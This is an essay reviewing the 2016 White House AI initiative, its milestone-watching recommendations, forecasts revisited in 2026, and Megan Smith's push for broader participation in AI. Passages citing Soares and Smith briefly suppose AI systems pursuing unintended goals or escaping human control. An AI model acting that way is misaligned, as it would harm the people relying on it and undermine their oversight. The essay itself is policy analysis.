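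Many commenters were at least as skeptical. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as based on a mistaken belief that machines could become sentient. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, was instead worried about systems that pursue the goals we give them too well, when those goals are not quite what we intended. The Chamber's argument doesn't apply to this concern, because such systems would not need to be sentient.

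In *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, MIRI staff called the report "very promising" and its policy recommendations on general AI reasonable. Officials had taken the subject seriously, discussed open safety problems and endorsed long-term research, which was most of what MIRI had asked for.

The committee's first reason holds only if there is plenty of time. If there are decades to spare, funding safety research and improving testing are good ideas whether or not the fears are justified. But other measures, such as legal power to inspect a dangerous system or stop its release, are worthwhile mainly if the fears are justified. These take years to set up, so a government that waits until it is sure may be too late.

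The subcommittee's answer to this problem was to watch for warning signs. Researchers at the workshops and meetings had suggested three kinds of milestones:

- **Broader tasks.** One system handles a wide range of loosely defined work, like a robot that can do all the routine housecleaning a person can.
- **Unified methods.** One method solves problems that used to need several.
- **Specific technical advances.** The usual example was transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another faster. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

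Under Recommendation 10, the AI subcommittee would monitor progress, update the list of milestones and report regularly to senior officials. Under Recommendation 11, the government would watch for milestones in other countries. Under Recommendation 12, industry would keep the government informed, including about milestones that might be close.

Obama took a similar view in a Wired interview that MIRI quoted. He saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" for general AI, so that people would see it coming, perhaps over three to five decades, and have time to respond.

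### How the forecasts and recommendations held up

The White House met the only deadline in the recommendations by publishing the economics report in December, but it could carry out that recommendation itself.

It is harder for an outsider to tell whether the milestone reporting ever took place. Garris still listed milestones among the report's themes in 2017, but he mentioned no reports to senior officials about them in his slides. Such reports could have been internal, since the subcommittee was asked only to "consider" telling the public. This uncertainty is a serious flaw because the government's relaxed view of superintelligence depended heavily on this warning system.

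The forecast was doubtful even in 2016. Holdren and Smith wrote in the cover letter that machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by October 2036. Yet the report also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave general AI at least a 50 percent chance by 2040. It is hard to see how both could be right unless nearly all the progress came between 2036 and 2040. The report also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than chance.

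Ten years later, the forecast has not been proved wrong, but it looks much less certain. Large language models have largely met two of the three milestones, unified methods and transfer learning. The third, a housecleaning robot, was a poor test because it depends on a machine's hands as much as on its intelligence.

AI systems also do a growing share of ordinary professional work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best system succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model had reached 41.3 percent. A system that still falls short on most projects does not meet the October report's definition of general AI, but the "broad chasm" the report described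 has narrowed a great deal.

Most AI labs published their findings in 2016, but the National Science and Technology Council warned that competition could make them more secretive, which would make progress harder to monitor. To address this, it asked companies to share information voluntarily.

The government has since gone much further. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Officials can now examine a model instead of relying on a company's account of its progress, but the public may learn less than it did in 2016.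 In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

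## What Megan Smith said the initiative was for

Felten presented the initiative mainly as a way for the government to follow AI's progress, manage its risks and improve public services. Smith talked more about who should take part. She did so in a keynote to more than 300 people at the Stanford workshop on June 23, 2016.

According to Stanford University's *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence’s social benefits*, Smith described government uses of AI and similar techniques, from planning space missions to forecasting job growth. She said the larger challenge was to bring "humanity's greatest talent" to the development and direction of AI by opening up the discussion, and asked how to "make sure we are bringing everyone into this conversation." She then previewed a way for anyone to give an opinion, which the White House expected to announce the following Monday. This was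 the request for information that OSTP published on June 27.

Smith seems to have thought that "humanity's greatest talent" and "everyone" overlapped, even though they sound like different groups, because she believed that a lot of talent goes unnoticed. "I see talent everywhere and in everyone," she said in a 2018 interview, Nextgov's *What Inclusivity Really Means*. If she was right, inviting everyone is a good way to find the best people.

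Smith's concern about who takes part predated the AI initiative. While in office, she told an interviewer that the technology industry had made "no progress in the past 30 years" on implicit and institutional bias (TechRadar's *How do we get more women in tech?*). The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke after Smith at the workshop, applied the same concern to AI, arguing that its future depended on the people who make it, and so partly on getting more women into computer science.

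Smith wanted people to have a say in AI policy, help build the technology, and share in its benefits. In the cover letter of the October report, she and Holdren wrote that industry, civil society and government should give everyone a chance to help build "an AI-enhanced society" and a share of its benefits. The letter is weaker evidence of Smith's own views than her talk, because two people signed it and their staff may have drafted it, but its ideas are very close to hers.

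### Technologists at the policy table

The CTO's office had a broader aim of bringing people who understand technology into policymaking. On the office's White House web page, staff called this adding "TQ," or "tech quotient." They also wrote that the office worked to "anticipate and guard against the consequences" of new technologies.

The office wrote those words, but Smith made the argument about technologists herself. In Axios' *Exit Interview with America's Chief Technology Officer*, as the administration was ending, she said she had found plenty of policy talent in government. But outside places like NASA and DARPA, she said, "what was missing was a principal-level technologist in each of the rooms." In 2018 she compared the technologist's seat to that of a surgeon general or chief economist, according to IT World Canada's *Solving problems, not machine learning, should be tech industry’s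 focus*.

The AI initiative was a product of this approach. Holdren and Smith (2017) credited the White House's Tech Policy Task Force with starting it in *Exit Memo*, their joint account of OSTP's work. The task force brought together technologists and members of other White House policy councils. Alexander Macgillivray, a deputy CTO who had been Twitter's general counsel, told Axios that his accomplishments included creating the task force and "kickstarting the AI strategy." Neither account identifies who first had the idea, but together they suggest it came from Smith's staff or people working closely with them.

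Putting technologists in every room is in some tension with bringing everyone into the conversation. In Increment's *Interview: Megan Smith* (2019), Smith said the administration had brought in more than 500 people, including builders of Amazon, Facebook, Google and Twitter. A union official might reasonably ask whether this broadened the conversation or gave the industry a larger part in it. The office's answer was that technologists should join economists and lawyers on a team, not replace them. That is a good answer if the technologists are independent enough to challenge companies, as Felten had done before he joined, but less reassuring if they expect to return to the companies they are advising on.

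The arrangement also depended on each new president. Holdren and Smith urged the next administration to include groups like the task force in core policymaking bodies such as the National Security Council. But a later White House could leave the technologist's position vacant, as Biden's did with the CTO post throughout his presidency.

### What Smith took from the workshops

In her exit interview, Smith said Obama had pushed for a public conversation about AI "because we all have to go through this change together." She described the workshops as "town halls" led by Felten and Lyons. That description is generous, because the events consisted largely of talks and panels by experts rather than residents questioning officials, as is usual at a town hall, although anyone could watch online.

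Smith drew a lesson about "digital dividends," a World Bank term for the wider benefits of digital technology. She wanted the government to use data science not only for NASA and self-driving cars but also for "more intractable problems," such as those of the Labor Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and to modernize the services those departments deliver. She also wanted to improve the skills of all Americans, as the country had done when it moved from farming to industry.

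This aim matched the promise about government services in Felten's May post. Smith thought such changes would last. "Practice makes permanent," she said, adding that departments were delighted when her team helped them upgrade their work. She was too optimistic about AI in social services, which within two years was no longer assured a place at the top level of the interagency work.

### Her views after leaving office

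Smith sounded more worried about AI after she left office. At a Fortune conference on November 14, 2017, she said that the "robot apocalypse" Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned about "could happen." Shen reported in *Former U.S. CTO* (2017) that Smith hoped to avoid it by broadening participation and thinking hard about what values people want. She also asked whether AI should learn from human behavior at all, "because we do some bad things," and called for discussion of how to control weaponized AI.

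Puneet Kaur Ahira, Smith's co-founder at the company shift7, said that only about 10,000 people in roughly seven countries were coding all of AI, and that they were training systems on "very biased" data. Smith clearly shared the general concern, but her own claims were less specific.

Broader participation is a much better remedy for bias than for loss of control. People from different backgrounds may notice that a system works badly for them, and can object before a company releases it. But a diverse team can still build a system it can't control if nobody knows how to control such a system. The best case for Smith's view is that people outside the industry have less to gain from moving fast and might insist on more caution. She did not claim that her remedy was sure to work. She said of Hawking and Musk, "maybe they're right, maybe they're not. But let's at least try."

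Her later remarks mostly returned to participation:

- In 2018 she and Li appeared together at the SXSW festival in a session on broadening who creates AI. The description in SXSW's *Democratizing AI for Individuals & Organizations* called for removing "systemic barriers of entry," but participants write these texts jointly, so the words may not be hers.
- That year she also told a Canadian audience that people should own their "digital self," but warned against over-regulating online platforms. She was answering a question about Cambridge Analytica, the firm that had misused Facebook users' data.
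- In 2019 she told Increment that technology companies needed more humanities and ethics in their work, just as government needed more technologists.
- Early in Biden's presidency, she called inclusion one of the biggest challenges in technology, especially in AI, according to The Sociable's *Megan Smith, shift7 CEO and former U.S. CTO, speaks at Horasis*.

She also joined the board of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against bias in AI, according to a biography from Harvard's Shorenstein Center.

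### How her aims compared with Felten's

At the New York workshop in July 2016, Felten said people had two responsibilities: "to make the benefits of A.I. a reality" and "to address the risks of A.I." (Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America*). In the May post, he said the new subcommittee would watch for technical milestones and get agencies to use AI. Felten's remarks alone might suggest that the initiative was about managing a technology, and Smith's alone that it was about opening up an industry.

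Smith's and Felten's aims overlapped a good deal, though. In his post, seven weeks before Smith's keynote, Felten invited "anyone interested" to learn about AI and give input. One of his examples in New York was using data to link people with affordable housing, which is close to what Smith wanted for the housing department.

Felten's views overlapped even more clearly with Smith's in December 2018, when he spoke to AI researchers at a conference in Montreal. He told them to stop assuming they knew what was best for people, and said that "those whose lives we are going to change should have some say." He also urged them to fight to be in the room with political decision-makers, as reported in Axios' *AI makers get political* (2018).

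There is no record of Smith and Felten disagreeing about AI. Smith's 2017 comment about a robot apocalypse comes closest, since the October report, which they both worked on, played down superintelligence as a guide to current policy. But she made the comment after leaving office, and broader participation was already one of the report's themes. Their difference in emphasis probably came from their jobs. Felten had to produce reports and run a subcommittee, while Smith was responsible for an office that also worked on diversity, education and entrepreneurship.

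### Broadening who builds AI

In the October report, the National Science and Technology Council called diversity one of the most critical challenges for computer science and AI. Women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates, down from a peak of 37 percent in 1984, and 13.7 percent of participants at the 2015 Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of that year's largest on AI research. The council also wrote that racial and ethnic minorities were severely underrepresented, but gave no figures.

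Textio, a startup that applies AI to the text of job postings, analyzed 78,768 engineering listings and found that those for software engineers in machine intelligence were worded in favor of men, with a bias score more than twice that of any other sector. Textio had a commercial interest in the finding, but the conference figure also suggests that AI was even more male than computer science as a whole.

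Recommendation 14 proposed a modest response, in which the AI subcommittee and NITRD would start a study of the AI workforce with the council's committee on science education to identify ways to increase the workforce's size, quality and diversity. The study had no deadline, numerical target or budget. The subcommittee's charter was no stronger, since, as Garris summarized it, the relevant function was to include AI in existing diversity efforts.

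In their January 2017 memo, Holdren and Smith wrote that the AI reports detailed how the government could develop a diverse AI workforce and address "the current limited diversity in the technical-leadership ranks." That gave the reports too much credit, because a call for a study doesn't explain how to do either. A separate November 2016 report by OSTP and the government's personnel agency gave more practical advice, recommending that agencies build safeguards against bias into their reviews of research proposals. The administration's Computer Science for All program might also have changed who builds AI, but only after the schoolchildren it reached had grown up.

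It is also uncertain how much a more diverse workforce would improve AI. Smith told Axios that "all of the research shows that diverse teams make better decisions." The October report was more careful, noting commenters' argument that diverse developers help to avoid biased algorithms but acknowledging that research on the effects of diversity in AI was still lagging and that more would be useful.

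A story from the New York workshop illustrates both sides. A reporter searched for the name of Latanya Sweeney, a Black researcher at Harvard, and found an ad for arrest records, although Sweeney had never been arrested. Sweeney then found in a study that such ads appeared significantly more often with names common among Black people. According to Inverse, Google's algorithm favored ads that drew clicks, and people had clicked on these ads more often when they appeared with such names. A more diverse group of engineers could have written the same algorithm and received the same clicks, but it took someone whom the system had treated badly to investigate it, which supports Smith's view. Sweeney also said Google could easily have fixed the problem and chose not to, so people who notice a bias also need the power to correct it.

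### Who joined the conversation

Smith's open invitation may have reached mostly people who were already engaged with AI. OSTP published its request in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, which few people read casually. MIRI, for example, already worked on AI safety and had good reason to respond. Felten and Lyons said the responses came from individuals, academics, nonprofits and industry, but did not say how many came from each group.

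The invitation reached some outsiders. The first 17 entries in the responses released by the Office of Science and Technology Policy came from 14 people, including a writer, two students, an unemployed person, a self-described truck driver and someone at a theological seminary in Budapest. These entries may not be typical, since organizations often take longer to prepare their comments.

The chance to comment also did not guarantee influence. The truck driver's warning about automation was three sentences long. Chris Nicholson of Skymind, whose response covered four of OSTP's topics, raised the same problem, estimated the number of truckers at 3.5 million, and suggested exploring a basic income to soften the loss of jobs. The driver had more at stake, but an official writing a report could do much more with Nicholson's answer.

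Still, an open request takes little effort, and it lets people raise concerns officials would not have thought to ask about. The number of responses also grows with public interest, as shown by the far larger response to the second Trump administration's request. In both cases, officials would probably have heard from fewer outsiders through an invitation-only process.

The White House could have done more to find people who would not come on their own. TechHire, a job-training program that Smith counted among her office's accomplishments, was active in 70 communities and had graduates in places like eastern Kentucky and Anchorage. Even one AI workshop with a TechHire community would have brought in people the university hosts were unlikely to invite.

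Smith later used a better method at the United Nations Solutions Summit, which supports people working on global development problems. In 2019, more than 1,400 people from 141 countries applied to present their ideas or help with the selection, she told Increment. The organizers then chose a group of speakers balanced by gender, region and topic. If OSTP had requested comments earlier, it could have done something similar in 2016 by inviting a varied group of respondents, including the truck driver, to speak at the later workshops.
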